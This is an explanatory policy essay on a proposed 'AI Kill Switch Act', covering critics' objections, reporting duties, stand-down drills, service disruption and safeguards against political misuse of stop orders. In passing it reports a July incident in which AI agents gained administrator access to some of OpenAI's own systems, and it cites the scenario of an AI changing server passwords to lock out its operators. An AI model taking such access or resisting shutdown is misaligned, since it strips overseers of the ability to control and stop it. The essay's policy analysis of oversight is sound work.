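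Outside checks of the developers themselves are mostly voluntary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Such evaluators would have more freedom than METR had in investigating the July attack. But the arrangement would rest on contracts, whereas Perez argues for a legal right to inspect models and challenge a company's findings. In a limited trial from 2027 to 2030, Connecticut can approve up to five organisations to verify AI models, and developers can choose whether to take part.

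### Objections to a legal power to stop AI

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act doubt that it would stop the emergencies it is meant for. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July attack supports his view. OpenAI identified the agents as its own only a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, so no official could have known during the attack which company to send an order to.

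This supports adding a reporting duty more than it supports leaving out the power to stop agents. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs since May, and an early report might have brought in someone with a different view of the risk. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers companies' voluntary reports insufficient and calls for mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious incidents. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability would also help when no order arrives in time, because the company could shut the agents down itself.

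The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to science fiction scenarios, such as an AI locking out its operators by changing the passwords on its servers. Part of that scenario has already happened, since the agents in July gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. A legal duty to have a kill switch would therefore achieve little unless the means of checking and enforcing a stop order worked independently of the agent, as Perez recommends.

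Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the official standard and stop competing to do better. That could well happen if inspectors only read documents, but it is less likely if companies have to pass stand-down drills run by an outsider, because the result then depends on whether the agents stop. There is also little sign that competition has produced the commitment he hopes for. Perez found that none of the safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a model that is already running, although the companies have stopped models in practice.

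Disruption is a more serious problem. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses may lose services they depend on. An order against one provider could stop work at thousands of firms whose agents had done nothing wrong, as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June showed on a smaller scale. The bill's graduated measures would reduce the damage, and officials could require developers to move customers to a backup or an older version. Perez also proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities maintain a minimum service that doesn't need AI.

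Critics also fear that an official who can shut down a widely used model could do so to punish a company or favour its competitors. In June, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic disputed that the danger justified a withdrawal. The bill has some safeguards. It would not give officials direct access to a company's servers, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, receive a decision within five days and then go to court. But the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the bill sets no time limit on it and no conditions for restarting the system.

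Perez proposes that every emergency order give its reasons, name the activity to be stopped, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless officials show it is still needed. These limits would not slow the first hours of a stop, when speed matters most, but would make it harder to keep a system off for political reasons. Companies would also need a secure way to check that an order is genuine, since a forged one could shut down thousands of businesses at once.
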